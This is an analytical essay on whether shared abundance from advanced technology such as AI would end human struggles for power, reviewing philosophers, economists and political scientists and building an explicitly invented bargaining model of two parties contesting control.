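# The desire for power and control, and whether material wealth satisfies it

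## What the claim says: power, autonomy and satiation

The desire for power is the wish to decide what happens to other people. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have all studied it, and they have repeatedly asked whether anyone ever gets enough. People mostly do get enough of ordinary goods. A second house adds less to a person's life than the first, and a tenth adds hardly anything. The claim at issue is that people never get enough control over other people or events, so making everyone rich would not end struggles over who is in charge.

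Two companies, or two governments, could be about to deploy a powerful technology and have already agreed on how to share the money, with enough for each to have anything money can buy from then on. But only one of them can decide what the technology does. If both wanted control only as a way to get rich, they have nothing left to dispute, but if one of them wants to be the party that decides, the money does not settle the dispute.

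Discussions of advanced AI contain both halves of this case. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes a possible abundance that would give everyone a lifestyle today's billionaires would envy. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promises to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible, and says it does not want power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". SiliconANGLE (2026) reports in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* that OpenAI's chief executive told a podcaster in August 2026 that he fears a handful of companies or people will end up controlling AI while nobody else has a say. Someone who thought sharing the wealth would settle everything would have much less reason to worry about control as well.

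### Power over others, autonomy and status

"Power" covers several things that tend to occur together. A woman who owns an engineering firm with forty staff, for example, has power over others, meaning the ability to determine what happens to them. She sets their pay, and they have to live with her decision whether or not they agree. She also has autonomy, meaning control over her own life and freedom from interference by others, because she sets her own hours and answers to no boss. And she has status, because people in her trade look up to her.

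She could have any of these without the rest. If she retired, she would keep her autonomy and probably most of her status, but lose her power over the staff. A middle manager in a strict company has some power over others and very little autonomy.

Psychologists often define power to include both power over others and autonomy. *Exploring Negative Beliefs About Power*, an article on why people think the powerful immoral, adopts a definition of power as "the ability to control resources, own and others". It calls control over other people's resources and outcomes "influence" (what this report calls power over others) and control over one's own autonomy. In its first study, 397 users of Amazon's MTurk, a marketplace for small online jobs, imagined either powerful or powerless people and rated them on seven-point scales. The influence items included being "in control of other people", and the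 autonomy items included being "independent from other people". The powerful scored 5.88 on average for influence and the powerless 2.22. The averages for autonomy were 5.77 and 2.76. So people expect the two to go together, although they can tell them apart. A model with two separate factors fitted the answers better than a model with one, but the researchers had not registered this analysis in advance.

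The distinction between power and autonomy matters because somebody who says "I want power" may only want to be free of her boss, and experiments suggest that this is what most people want. Autonomy is also easier to share, since in principle everyone can have a good deal of it at once. The owner's power over her staff, however, reduces their autonomy, because every decision she makes for them is one they do not make for themselves. Control over a single decision is a constant-sum good, meaning that its total is fixed and one party's gain is another's loss. The two parties with the technology can divide control by taking turns or giving each other a veto, but they cannot increase the total.

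### Wanting power for itself, and having enough

*Power Basis Theory* (Pratto, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes two explanations from earlier research for why people want power. One is that power enables people to get what they want. On this view the desire is instrumental, and people want power only as a means to something else, such as safety, money or a policy. The other is that people who are hungry for power have peculiar motivations, which would make the desire at least partly intrinsic, with the person valuing power over others for its own sake. Psychologists who study lasting differences between people use the term "power motive" for a disposition to find having an impact on other people rewarding.

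An offer to buy the engineering firm can help distinguish an instrumental desire for power from an intrinsic one. Suppose the buyer pays the owner enough to live in luxury for life, leaves her free to do as she likes, and keeps her name over the door. She gives up only the right to make decisions for forty people. If she refuses because she expects the buyer to wreck the firm or sack people she is fond of, her desire for power is instrumental, even though money has nothing to do with it. If she refuses without any such worry, she is giving up a large sum to keep power that brings her nothing else, which suggests an intrinsic preference for power. An observer who sees only the refusal can't tell which desire explains it.

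Satiation is the point at which more of a good adds little or nothing to how much a person wants or values it. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes guessed where this point lies. He expected the standard of life in progressive countries to be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He also divided human needs into two classes. Absolute needs are those we feel whatever our neighbours have, and he thought people might satisfy these sooner than anyone expected. Relative needs are those we feel only if meeting them lifts us above our fellows, and these "may indeed be insatiable", because they rise with the general standard of life.

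Keynes's "desire for superiority" is closer to a desire for status than for power over others, since a person can be superior to her neighbours without giving them orders. But the two desires may have the same structure, because a person's status or power depends on what other people lack. Keynes also expected many people to go on blindly chasing wealth after the need for it had gone, "unless they can find some plausible substitute". He did not say what the substitute might be, but power is an obvious candidate.

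### Drexler's abundance argument

By contrast, the abundance argument holds that a vast increase in resources makes a fair share worth more to each party than fighting for a larger one. Eric Drexler, a senior research fellow at RAND Europe who works on the strategic effects of advanced AI, has put the argument in a simple mathematical form.

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2024) starts with two actors dividing a fixed 1 unit of resources, so whatever one gains the other loses. He uses the logarithm of resources to measure their value to their owner. This is a standard way to express diminishing returns, and it means that going from $100,000 to $200,000 counts for as much as going from $100 million to $200 million. He then increases the total, first by half and then a thousandfold, and compares what each actor gets from an equal split with what it gets from taking 90%.

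He shows this with diagrams, but the set-up determines the numbers. Let each actor start with 0.5, and let utility be the natural logarithm of holdings.

| Change in utility from the starting point | Total grows 1.5-fold | Total grows 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal share | +0.41 | +6.91 |
| Taking 90% | +0.99 | +7.50 |
| Extra from taking 90% instead of half | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Ending up with the other 10% | −1.20 | +5.30 |

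With the smaller expansion, an actor that grabs 90% more than doubles its gain and leaves the other worse off than before. With the larger one, even an actor that gets only a tenth ends up far ahead of where it began. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, pointed out that when the total grows by half, taking 90% of everything hurts the other party more than taking all of the new resources. But when it grows a thousandfold, taking all of the new resources is greedier, because it leaves the other party with 0.5 instead of 100.

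The last step in the argument is that grabbing a larger share is risky, because it provokes opposition. The resulting fight may do far more harm than the extra share was worth, and Drexler mentions global destruction. Each actor therefore does best to aim for a division that the others find reasonably fair.

In the third row of the table, the extra utility from taking 90% of the pie instead of half is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, whatever the size of the pie. Under log utility, then, abundance does not make the larger share any less attractive. It does change how that extra utility compares with the gain an actor already has, since 0.59 is almost one and a half times 0.41 but less than a tenth of 6.91. That comparison only matters if a fight puts the 6.91 at risk. If fighting destroyed nothing and only decided who got the 90% and who got the 10%, the chance of winning needed to make a fight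 worthwhile would be the same at either size. So the argument also needs the premise that the parties can lose the expansion itself by fighting, and this premise seems at least as important to the argument as diminishing returns.

Drexler noticed the difficulty with log utility. In a footnote, he imagines someone who receives $100,000 a year and faces one of two choices. In the first, her income either stays the same or doubles. In the second, it rises to either $100 million or $200 million. A logarithmic model values the difference equally in both cases, but most people, he writes, would be far more motivated to double their current income than to double a life-changing windfall. He concludes that the value people see in an outcome depends on their circumstances when they judge it, and that his argument requires the parties to face what is in effect one decision about the whole expansion.

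This is plausible psychology, but it does not follow from log utility. Drexler is less careful in a footnote to *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a later retrospective on his essays. He writes that under logarithmic utility and a single large move, the value of capturing a greater share diminishes, but on a strict reading it stays the same.

The condition that the parties make a single decision is also demanding. Seventeen successive expansions of 50% amount to an almost thousandfold expansion. Parties that considered only the next expansion each time would face the choice in the left-hand column of the table seventeen times, with the same temptation to grab. Drexler contrasts his scenario with ordinary growth of about 3.5% a year, at which a thousandfold expansion would take about two centuries.

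### The exception for power

People compete for more than resources, and Drexler discusses some of their other goals. His case is stronger because some desires are satiable and because information goods, which one person can use without depriving another, are growing in importance. Competition for status is harder to resolve, but he thinks abundance eases it because large differences in wealth become compatible with a high standard of living for all. In the 2018 talk, he imagines billionaires staying on top and building starships while the world's poorest have "only" orbital spacecraft. But he writes in the 2024 essay that the value placed on power over others "remains problematic", and he connects it with the security of unequal actors.

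The table does not help here, because if everyone's wealth were multiplied by a thousand, the engineering firm would still have forty staff and one person who sets their pay. If anything, the owner would have less power over the staff, since people that rich could afford to quit. Making everyone richer may therefore reduce this kind of power. But there would still be only one position of control over the technology that produced the wealth, and whoever held it would decide more than before.

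Drexler's answer to the security problem is defence. He said in 2018 that people object to others having vast resources because the owners tend to use them at everyone else's expense, and he argues that good enough defensive systems could prevent this. If he is right, such systems would protect autonomy and so satisfy a party that sought control only for fear of being controlled. They would not satisfy a party that wants to control others, because they would stop it from doing so. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) suggested that what AI systems might choose to do is a relatively tractable problem, and that this draws attention to what humans might choose to do with them.

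### Three claims that evidence can test

The statement that wealth will not end struggles for power is too loose to check as it stands. It contains three separate claims.

1. Some people want power over others for its own sake.
2. Wealth does not reduce that wish.
3. Power itself does not satisfy it, so that people who get some go on wanting more.

Any of these could be false while the others were true. If nobody valued power for its own sake, the owner would sell her firm as soon as she felt sure that the buyer would treat it well. If wealth did weaken the desire for power, making people rich would calm them, though by changing what they want rather than by compensating them for not getting it. And if power satisfied the people who held it, a rich society could keep most of them content with modest domains, such as a firm of forty people, a town council or a football club. Only people who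 kept wanting more power as they gained it would still compete for the most powerful position.

These questions need different evidence. The best sign of an intrinsic preference for power is that people give up money for it when it brings them nothing else. Testing whether wealth weakens the desire for power means comparing people of different means, or the same people before and after they become rich. Whether power satisfies people is the hardest question to study, because it takes years to find out. Much laboratory work relies on power priming, which makes people feel powerful or powerless for a few minutes, usually by having them recall an episode from their lives. This is not much like holding power for a decade, as someone running a firm might.

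The claim requires only that some people want power for its own sake, not that most do. In the case of the two parties and the technology, it is enough for one party to want power, because the other then has to resist or submit. An average over the whole population can therefore mislead in either direction, and it matters a good deal whether the people who want power most are also the ones who get near it.

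A power struggle among the rich does not by itself show that anyone in it wants power for its own sake. Both parties might be content with their wealth and take no pleasure in command, yet still fight for control because each fears what the other would do with it, or because they disagree about what the technology should be for. More money would not resolve the fear or the disagreement. Evidence of an intrinsic desire for power has to show that people still want it when neither of these motives is present.

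## Philosophical arguments that the wish for power has no limit

Some ancient Greek political thinkers believed that every revolution was fundamentally about property. One of them, Phaleas of Chalcedon, proposed to prevent revolutions by giving all citizens equal possessions. In an established city, he would have done this through dowries, which rich families would pay but not accept and poor families would accept but not pay. Aristotle, who discusses the plan in the second book of his *Politics*, thought it would do some good, though not much.

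Aristotle answers Phaleas's plan for equal property by examining why people commit crimes. Some steal because they are cold or hungry, and they need a moderate amount of property and some work. Others have the necessities but crave more, and they need to learn temperance. A third group wants pleasures that bring no pain, and Aristotle sends them to philosophy because every other pleasure depends on other people. Equal property would help only the first group. But the greatest crimes come from excess, Aristotle says, and nobody becomes a tyrant to keep warm, so Phaleas's plan would stop petty crime but not tyranny. Nor would it stop quarrels over honour. Ordinary people fight because property is unequal, he says, but nobles fight because honours are equal and they think they deserve more.

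Aristotle's discussion of the tyrant supports the claim that wealth does not reduce the wish for power, at least where the wealth is modest. It is weaker evidence that anyone wants power for its own sake, because Aristotle doesn't say what the tyrant wants. If most pleasures depend on other people, a tyrant may want subjects mainly because they supply his luxuries. A society that could provide every luxury without making anyone a servant would remove that reason for tyranny. Aristotle did not have to consider such a society, since Phaleas proposed sharing out a fixed amount of land.

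Aristotle thought that people never get enough of ordinary goods. He remarks that two obols had once been sufficient pay, but as soon as people were used to it they wanted more, because desire by its nature has no limit. His remedy was to equalise desires instead of possessions, by training the better sort of people not to want more and preventing the rest from getting it. On this view, no desire stops by itself, including the desire for power, but education can restrain any of them.

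### Power as protection

The most famous statement that the desire for power never ends is in Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). In the chapter *Of the Difference of Manners*, he attributes to everyone a "restless desire of power after power" that stops only when they die, though he thought that some people would be content with a moderate amount.

1. Happiness is not a state of rest. People who get one thing they want go on to want another, and they stop only when they die.
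2. They therefore want to be sure of satisfying their future desires as well as their present ones.
3. Nobody can be sure of keeping the power and means he has now without acquiring more.
4. So everyone goes on seeking more power for as long as he lives.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. Suppose two neighbouring lords have a hundred soldiers each, and neither wants the other's land. Neither can be certain that his neighbour will stay content, so one of them hires fifty more men. The other is now less safe, so he hires a hundred. Both keep recruiting, though each wants only to keep what he has, and if they were ten times richer they would just hire larger armies.

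If someone could reliably guarantee both lords their land, the third premise would be false of them and they could stop recruiting. Hobbes writes that the cause of the restless desire is "not always" that a man hopes for greater delight or "cannot be content with a moderate power". The desire he goes on to explain is instrumental. His argument gives no reason to think that anyone values power over others for its own sake, although "not always" leaves room for such people. He also uses the word "power" broadly, to include riches, honour and command, so a miser saving for his old age would count as seeking power.

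Hobbes wanted everyone to obey a common power, and he thought comfort made people more willing to do so. Those who like ease and pleasure accept its protection, and so do those who love learning, because they need leisure. Needy, hardy men who dislike their present condition prefer to stir up trouble, hoping to improve it. This favours the abundance argument, since a very rich society would have many comfortable people and few needy ones. But it would still have men who are ambitious for military command, and they need wars, because nothing else brings military honour. It would also have men with a high opinion of their own political wisdom, whom Hobbes expected to be ambitious because nobody would honour that wisdom if they held no office.

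The problem with the remedy is that whoever protects everyone else has more power than any of them. Two parties that fear each other would each rather be the protector than let the other do it. Drexler's defensive systems are meant to avoid this by protecting each party without putting either in charge.

Fear can also make people submit to power instead of seeking it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the impulse to submit came from fear and was just as common as the impulse to command. In *Power*, Russell (1938) wrote that in acute danger most people look for an authority and obey it. When the First World War came, for example, the Pankhursts, who had led the militant campaign for women's votes, made their peace with the politician Lloyd George. Hobbes had noticed that a man who fears oppression either strikes first or looks for help from others. So we cannot predict from insecurity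 alone who will try to seize control and who will be relieved to see someone else take it.

### Power after comfort

Russell's main argument in *Power* rests on the human desire to expand rather than on fear. Animals are content to exist and reproduce, he says, but only imagination limits how far people want to expand: "Every man would like to be God, if it were possible". He concludes that once individuals and communities are sure of moderate comfort, they pursue power rather than wealth. They may go on making money as a means to power, or give up money to get more power, but in neither case is their basic motive economic.

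Russell gives the examples of Xerxes, who had plenty of food, clothes and wives when he set out to conquer Athens, and Newton, who kept working after his fellowship at Trinity College assured him a comfortable living. Only Xerxes is an example of the desire to rule people, since Newton wanted to understand how bodies move. If everyone were rich and had Newton's motives, there would be no struggle over who was in charge.

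Russell had an answer to this, though it weakens his theory. In his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?* (1950), he said that love of power is also the main motive for the pursuit of knowledge. Newton fits the theory if "power" includes mastery of nature. But one person can gain knowledge without another losing any, and a theory that covers both physics and conquest can't be used to predict which of them comfortable people will choose. The economic journalist Samuel Brittan makes a similar complaint about economic explanations of history in his 2004 preface to Russell's *Power*. One can always rescue them by adding world domination to the list of things Hitler found useful, but then they explain nothing.

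In the lecture, Russell also names four desires that nobody can fully satisfy: acquisitiveness, rivalry, vanity and love of power. He had once taken in two little girls from Estonia who had nearly starved in a famine. They had plenty to eat in his house, but spent their free time stealing potatoes from neighbouring farms and hoarding them. He concluded that people will want more however much they acquire, so he did not think they turn to power once they have enough goods. He thought the love of power was stronger than the love of goods, especially in energetic people, and that its influence on events was out of all proportion to the number of people who have it. Brittan accepts that the love of power is unevenly spread and may still be the main motive in social life, but he does not think Russell proved that it is.

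Russell claims that holding power increases the love of it. He says that before 1914 well-to-do ladies took more and more pleasure in ordering their servants about as they grew older, and that autocrats become more tyrannical as they discover what power can give them. If this is true, power does not satisfy the people who get it. But the evidence is thin. The ladies may have changed for other reasons, and an autocrat who loses his taste for ruling is likely to lose his position too, so the old autocrats we see are mostly those who kept it.

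Russell's example of the purest lover of power is Baron Holstein, who controlled German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906. Holstein lived in a slum and refused invitations to court, saying he had no court dress. He knew enough secrets to blackmail the Chancellor, but didn't use them to get money or fame. He is a good example of someone whom wealth would not have bought off. But Russell also says that Holstein used the blackmail to impose the foreign policy he preferred, which makes his desire for power look instrumental. He might have been content with a Chancellor who pursued the same policy unprompted, but Russell doesn't indicate whether he would have been.

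In *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics* (1946), Hans Morgenthau, a scholar of international politics, argued that the desire for power has no limit, unlike selfish desires for things like food and shelter, which serve survival and can be satisfied once a person has enough to survive. In his view, the desire for power concerns a person's position among other people and begins to matter once his survival is secure. No position is enough to satisfy it, so it would end only if he had nobody left to dominate and had become like God.

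If Morgenthau is right, abundance meets bodily needs but leaves the lust for domination unchanged. His argument assumes that people compare themselves with all of mankind, but somebody who cares about his standing in one village can reach the top of it and may never think about the next. Morgenthau also takes the drive itself as given. E-International Relations' *Nietszche, Morgenthau, and the Roots of Realism* describes the lust for power in his work as "axiomatic and limitless", and the journal essay *Scientific Man vs. Power Politics: A Pamphlet and Its Author between Two Academic Cultures* (2016) calls his book a dogmatic tract, written in bewilderment at American optimism about improving politics. Mollov (1998), in *Power and Spirituality*, argues that the Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr significantly influenced Morgenthau, and that both men thought nobody could fully understand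 the search for power without understanding man's spiritual side. That may be why Morgenthau's argument reads more like a doctrine of human pride than an empirical finding.

Even if the wish for power has no limit, wealth might still settle it, because a desire can go on forever and still be weak. Under Drexler's log utility, more money is always worth something, but less and less. Similarly, a man might always prefer ruling a little more of the world, yet give up the extra territory for a little money. When two parties dispute control of a technology, what matters is how much each would sacrifice or risk to get it. Experiments that put a price on power are meant to measure this. Of the arguments here, only Russell's addresses it. He remarks that people will forgo wealth for power, but doesn't say how much wealth.

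Russell concluded that the remedy was to divide power. In his *Autobiography* he summarised the 1938 book as arguing that social justice should mean making power as equal as is practicable, and that state ownership of land and capital is no advance unless the state is democratic and has ways to curb its officials. Whereas Phaleas wanted to equalise property and Aristotle wanted to equalise desires, Russell's proposal would leave people who love power as unsatisfied as before, but with less chance to act on their desire.

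### Money as an outlet

Keynes drew the opposite lesson from a similarly dark view of human nature. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he wrote that some people have dangerous inclinations, which the chance to make money can channel into something fairly harmless. Without this outlet, they may turn to cruelty and "the reckless pursuit of personal power and authority". He thought it better for a man to tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow citizens. He used this argument to defend significant inequalities of wealth, though much smaller ones than existed in his day.

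The argument holds only if money can substitute for power over others. Brittan explains that in a competitive market, money gives a rich man command of goods but leaves other people free to refuse him. He can get a goat if he wants one, but he has to find a willing seller and can't force a particular person to hand over a particular animal. Keynes knew that some people pursue wealth as a means to power over others, and claimed only that "sometimes at least it is an alternative", without giving evidence of how often. When wealth is a means to power, as with a man who buys newspapers to get his friends elected, pursuing it strengthens the desire it is supposed to divert.

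Money-making could remain an outlet for the desire for power even if everyone became so rich that money hardly mattered, as long as the money-makers mostly enjoy the game. People already compete hard for chess ratings, which they can't spend. Keynes thought that much lower stakes would serve just as well once the players were used to them, and that financiers and entrepreneurs were so fond of their craft that they would do it for far less money.

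But some of them may enjoy having people depend on them. Once her staff could afford to quit, the owner of the engineering firm might no longer get what she had liked from business. On Keynes's premises, she would then be more likely to look for power elsewhere, such as in politics. Abundance could therefore make struggles for control worse. Keynes expected capital to stop being scarce within one or two generations, and welcomed the end of the capitalist's "oppressive power" to exploit its scarcity, but he did not ask in that chapter whether anyone would miss that power. He allowed that an ideal society might teach or breed people to take no interest in the stakes, which is close to Aristotle's remedy, but he warned against confusing the task of changing human nature with the task of managing it.

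The same chapter contains a better argument for the calming effect of wealth. Keynes says that dictators expect to find war exciting and work on the natural belligerence of their peoples. Population pressure and the struggle for markets make this easier, so a country that could keep its own people employed would have less reason to fight. Prosperity could then prevent a war without changing what the dictator wants, if it left him with too few followers. Aristotle's division of grievances supports this argument, since he holds that the common people quarrel about property and only the nobles about honour. However, Hobbes holds that comfortable subjects are also the readiest to obey, so wealth may also make it harder to raise an army against a ruler.

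### A ruler who is rich and safe

Hobbes and Russell can both explain why a poor or frightened man seizes power. They disagree about a king who has more money than he can spend, no enemy who can remove him, and a guarantee that he would stay rich and safe if he retired.

Hobbes says that kings who have secured their power by laws at home and wars abroad go on to new desires. Some want fame from new conquests, some want ease and sensual pleasure, and some want to be admired for their skill in an art. Only the first group seeks more power, and it does so for fame. Russell would expect a king to keep his throne and want more power every year, because only omnipotence could completely satisfy him. Morgenthau would expect him to seek power over people he did not yet rule. Keynes would presumably try to redirect his ambition into business.

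Historical anecdotes seldom decide between these views. When the Prussian general Blücher saw Napoleon's palaces in 1814, he called him a fool for running after Moscow when he had all this. Russell takes the story to show that Napoleon preferred power to comfort and glory. But Napoleon was surrounded by hostile states, and Hobbes could say that he marched on Moscow to secure what he had, or for fame. Similarly, a modern dictator may refuse to retire because he fears prison. The most informative cases are therefore rulers who could have left office safely.

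In his chapter on Phaleas, Aristotle tells of a ruler who offered to give up his town for money. Autophradates was about to besiege Atarneus, which Eubulus held. Eubulus told him to work out how long the siege would take and what it would cost, and said he would leave at once for less than that. Autophradates thought about it and called off the siege. Eubulus was apparently willing to sell his town, which neither Russell nor Morgenthau would have led us to expect. But he made the offer under threat of a siege, and if he had been safe, he might have asked for far more or refused to sell at all.

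## A bargaining model in which wealth grows and control does not

If a ruler like Eubulus were in no danger, his price for his town would depend on how much he likes ruling compared with the things money buys. The illustrative model below uses simple arithmetic to make that comparison explicit. It takes the two actors from Drexler's abundance argument and gives each a taste for control. Its numbers are invented, not estimated from data, so it can't predict how often people would fight, but it is useful for finding out which assumptions matter.

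Two parties start with 0.5 units of consumption each, and a new technology is about to multiply the total. Each party's utility is:

utility = ln(consumption ÷ starting consumption) + k × (share of control)

The share of control runs from 0 to 1, and k measures how much a party cares about control. A party with k = 0 wants only money. With k = 1, it would give up half of the control in return for 1.65 times its current consumption. With k = 10, it would want 148 times its current consumption.

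The parties can share both resources and control equally, or they can fight. A party that fights wins with probability p and then takes 90% of the resources and all the control. If it loses, it keeps only its starting consumption and has no control, so its utility is zero. The abundance argument depends on the premise that the loser gets none of the expansion.

If the total grows G-fold, sharing is worth ln(G) + k/2 to each party, and winning is worth ln(1.8G) + k. Fighting pays when:

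p > (ln(G) + k/2) ÷ (ln(1.8G) + k)

A party that wants only money and expects a thousandfold expansion is better off fighting only if its chance of winning is above 6.91 ÷ 7.50, or 0.92. The table gives this threshold for other cases.

| k | Rise in consumption worth as much as half the control | Total grows 1.5-fold | Total grows 1,000-fold | Total grows 1,000,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
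| 1 | 1.65 times | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 148 times | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.77 |

With k = 0, abundance works much as Drexler hoped. A party with a three-in-four chance of winning would fight over the small expansion but share the thousandfold one. With k = 10, the same party would fight over both. Abundance still raises the chance of winning above which it would fight, from 0.49 to 0.68, but by much less than it does for a party that wants only money.

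As k increases, money matters less, and the choice approaches one between half of the control and a gamble on all of it. The threshold therefore moves towards 0.5, and at k = 100 it is 0.53 even for a thousandfold expansion. In principle, enough growth can outweigh any k, because a logarithm has no upper limit. But the total would have to grow by a factor of about 10²⁶ to make a party with k = 10 as cautious as the money-lover is when facing a thousandfold expansion.

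The 1.5-fold column overstates the value of fighting because it gives the winner 1.35 units (90%) and the loser 0.5, a total of 1.85 when only 1.5 exist. If the winner gets only the remaining 1 unit, the thresholds are 0.58 for k = 0 and 0.51 for k = 10. Going from the small expansion to the large one then raises the k = 0 threshold by about 0.33 and the k = 10 threshold by about 0.17, so the pattern is the same but weaker.

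### Changing one assumption at a time

Suppose that consumption beyond 100 times the starting level adds nothing. Once the total has grown a hundredfold, an equal share already gives a party with k = 0 the full benefit of consumption, so it would gain nothing even from certain victory. For a party with k = 10, the threshold reaches 0.66 at that point and stays there, however much richer everyone becomes. Satiable desires help Drexler's argument, as he claims, when people mostly want consumption, but for someone who badly wants control, satiation also limits how much there is to lose by fighting.

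If both parties keep an equal material share whatever happens, a fight decides only who is in charge. Sharing control is worth k/2 and fighting for it is worth p × k, so fighting is the better choice whenever p is above 0.5, for any positive k. The size of the expansion no longer affects the choice. An unconditional share may be fair and humane, but it removes the deterrent to fighting, because the loser is still rich.

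Because wars destroy things, a slight taste for control isn't enough to make a party fight. If the fight would halve what both parties consume, each loses 0.69 in log utility, and the threshold becomes 0.5 + 0.69/k. This is 0.57 for k = 10 and more than 1 for k = 1, so a party with k = 1 never fights. But halving a huge fortune lowers log utility by the same 0.69 as halving a small one, so further growth doesn't raise these thresholds. If its share is unconditional, a party that wanted control only to protect that share no longer has any reason to seek it.

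Both of these variants make half of the control worth half as much as all of it. If a party instead values control as the square root of its share, half is worth 0.71 of the whole, as it might be to someone who mainly wants a say or a veto. If it values control as the square of its share, half is worth only 0.25 of the whole, as it might be to someone who cannot stand having an equal. With an unconditional material share and a costless fight, these values are also the two parties' thresholds. Two evenly matched parties of the first kind would therefore both prefer to share control, while two of the second kind would both prefer to fight for it, whatever their wealth or k. So we need to know how people feel about sharing power as well as how much they want it.

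### When one party's control is another's loss

In the model, the shares of control always add up to one, which is right for a constant-sum good such as command over an army or over a technology that can follow only one policy at a time. Growth may even make such command more attractive, because whoever holds it can achieve more in a richer world. If a thousandfold expansion also doubled k from 10 to 20, the threshold would be 0.61 instead of 0.68.

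Autonomy is different because both parties can have it at once. A peaceful settlement can give a party that wants this kind of control the full k instead of half, and victory can't add any more. For k = 10 and a thousandfold expansion, the threshold rises from 0.68 to 0.97, which is higher than for a party that cares only about money. So a strong desire for autonomy makes peace more attractive, as long as the settlement protects that autonomy.

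Modest domains, such as firms and football clubs, lie somewhere between these cases. Growth could create more of them, but every boss needs subordinates, so not everyone can be a boss all the time. Someone could, however, take orders at work and run a football club at the weekend.

### Two kinds of dictator

The economist Ronald Wintrobe (1990), in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian*, described two dictators who differ roughly as parties with a low and a high k do. The "tinpot" wants palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts, and keeps only as much power as he needs to stay in office and enjoy them. The "totalitarian" maximises his power over the population. These are the two extremes, and in the formal model of Wintrobe's later book on dictatorship, according to The Independent Review (1999), dictators maximise a weighted average of power and personal consumption.

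The two types react to economic growth in opposite ways. The economists Islam and Winer (2001), in *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)*, set out the reasoning:

1. A dictator gets power from repression and from loyalty, which he can buy by handing out favours.
2. When the economy does well, people become more loyal to him.
3. A tinpot now has more power than he needs, so he spends less on repression and keeps the difference for himself. In a slump he has to repress more or lose office.
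4. A totalitarian has already increased repression to the point where any more would cost him so much loyalty that his power would fall. Extra loyalty moves that point, so in good times he represses more, and in a slump he has to ease off.

The tinpot wants power as a means to other ends, and he has a satiation point. That fits Wintrobe's observation that military dictators, whom he classes as tinpots, often hand power to civilians voluntarily. The totalitarian has no satiation point, and growth in his country makes the problem worse because a prosperous economy supplies the means of control. In the invented model above, wealth and control are separate, so growth at worst fails to calm anybody. Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, concluded that democracies that want to reduce repression under every type of dictator should attach human-rights conditions to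 aid and trade, and tighten them over time.

A ruler's type is hard to infer from his behaviour. According to *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of the same book, Wintrobe argued that the Shah of Iran made the classic mistake of a tinpot by relaxing repression when the economy got worse. But the theory predicts that a totalitarian would also relax repression in a slump. If a ruler who does this can count either as a totalitarian or as a tinpot who blundered, the theory is difficult to refute.

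Islam and Winer tested it on 128 countries between 1967 and 1992. They measured freedom by adding each country's published scores for civil liberties and political rights, which each run from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). They called a country totalitarian if its 1988 total was 13 or 14, tinpot if it was 5 to 12, and democratic if it was 4 or less. Then they looked at how freedom changed with economic growth, allowing for schooling and a few other differences between countries.

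Their results for totalitarian countries were mostly as Wintrobe predicted. Growth was associated with less freedom in their preferred estimates, and a shrinking economy with either more freedom or no change. The results for tinpots fitted his theory less well. There was good evidence that a shrinking economy reduced freedom, but in one of the two main versions of the analysis growth also reduced it, when it should have increased it under the theory. The results also depended on how they classified countries. When they also counted countries with a total of 12 as totalitarian, the predicted effect of growth disappeared.

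This modestly supports the view that prosperity can strengthen some rulers' hold on power. It is weaker evidence about what those rulers want, because Islam and Winer did not measure motives. They sorted countries by level of repression in 1988, so India and Botswana, with totals of 5, counted as tinpot dictatorships. A very repressive ruler, even one who maximises his power, may be acting out of fear or for a cause.

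### Why the parties might strike a bargain instead

In the invented model, the parties can only choose between an equal split and a fight. Real rivals can propose other deals, and the political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that there is almost always a deal both sides would prefer to war.

He imagines two people dividing $100. If they can't agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each of them, so they both do better with any division that gives each more than $30. More generally, if one side would win a war with probability p, and war would cost the two sides fractions c₁ and c₂ of what is at stake, both do better with any division that gives the first side a share between p − c₁ and p + c₂.

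The same reasoning applies to control. Suppose both parties have k = 10 and a guaranteed material share, that one of them would win a fight with probability 0.7, and that the fight would halve what each consumes. The stronger party would reject an equal split of control, but any split that gives it between 63% and 77% is better for both sides than fighting. With k = 100 the range shrinks to between 69.3% and 70.7%, because the lost consumption matters less relative to control. The range never quite disappears, so a strong desire for power leaves less room for compromise but doesn't rule it out.

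Fearon assumes here that the parties don't enjoy gambling over the stakes. Someone who values control as the square of his share does in effect enjoy it, since he prefers a 50% chance of full control to a guaranteed half. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, though Hitler may have been one.

Fearon also assumes that the parties can divide what they are disputing. A throne seems to be a counterexample, because only one person can hold it, and the Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince should become king of Spain. Fearon thinks indivisibility could explain a war in principle but seldom does in practice, because there are several ways to compromise over something indivisible.

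One side can buy the other out with a side payment. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

In the model, one party can buy the other's share of control if they differ enough in how much they value it. After a thousandfold expansion shared equally, each party has 500 units. A party with k = 1 would sell its half of the control for another 324 units, and a party with k = 10 would pay that. But if both have k = 10, the seller would want 74,000 units, and there are only 1,000 in the world. Making everyone richer doesn't help, because the price rises in proportion to the seller's wealth. Money can therefore settle a dispute over control only if at least one party doesn't care very much about it.

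**Linkage.** Most disputes involve several questions, and the parties may care about different ones. If each party gets its way on questions that account for 80% of what it values, both receive 0.8k from a settlement instead of 0.5k, even though their shares of control still add up to one. In the original model with k = 10 and a thousandfold expansion, this raises the threshold for fighting from 0.68 to 0.85.

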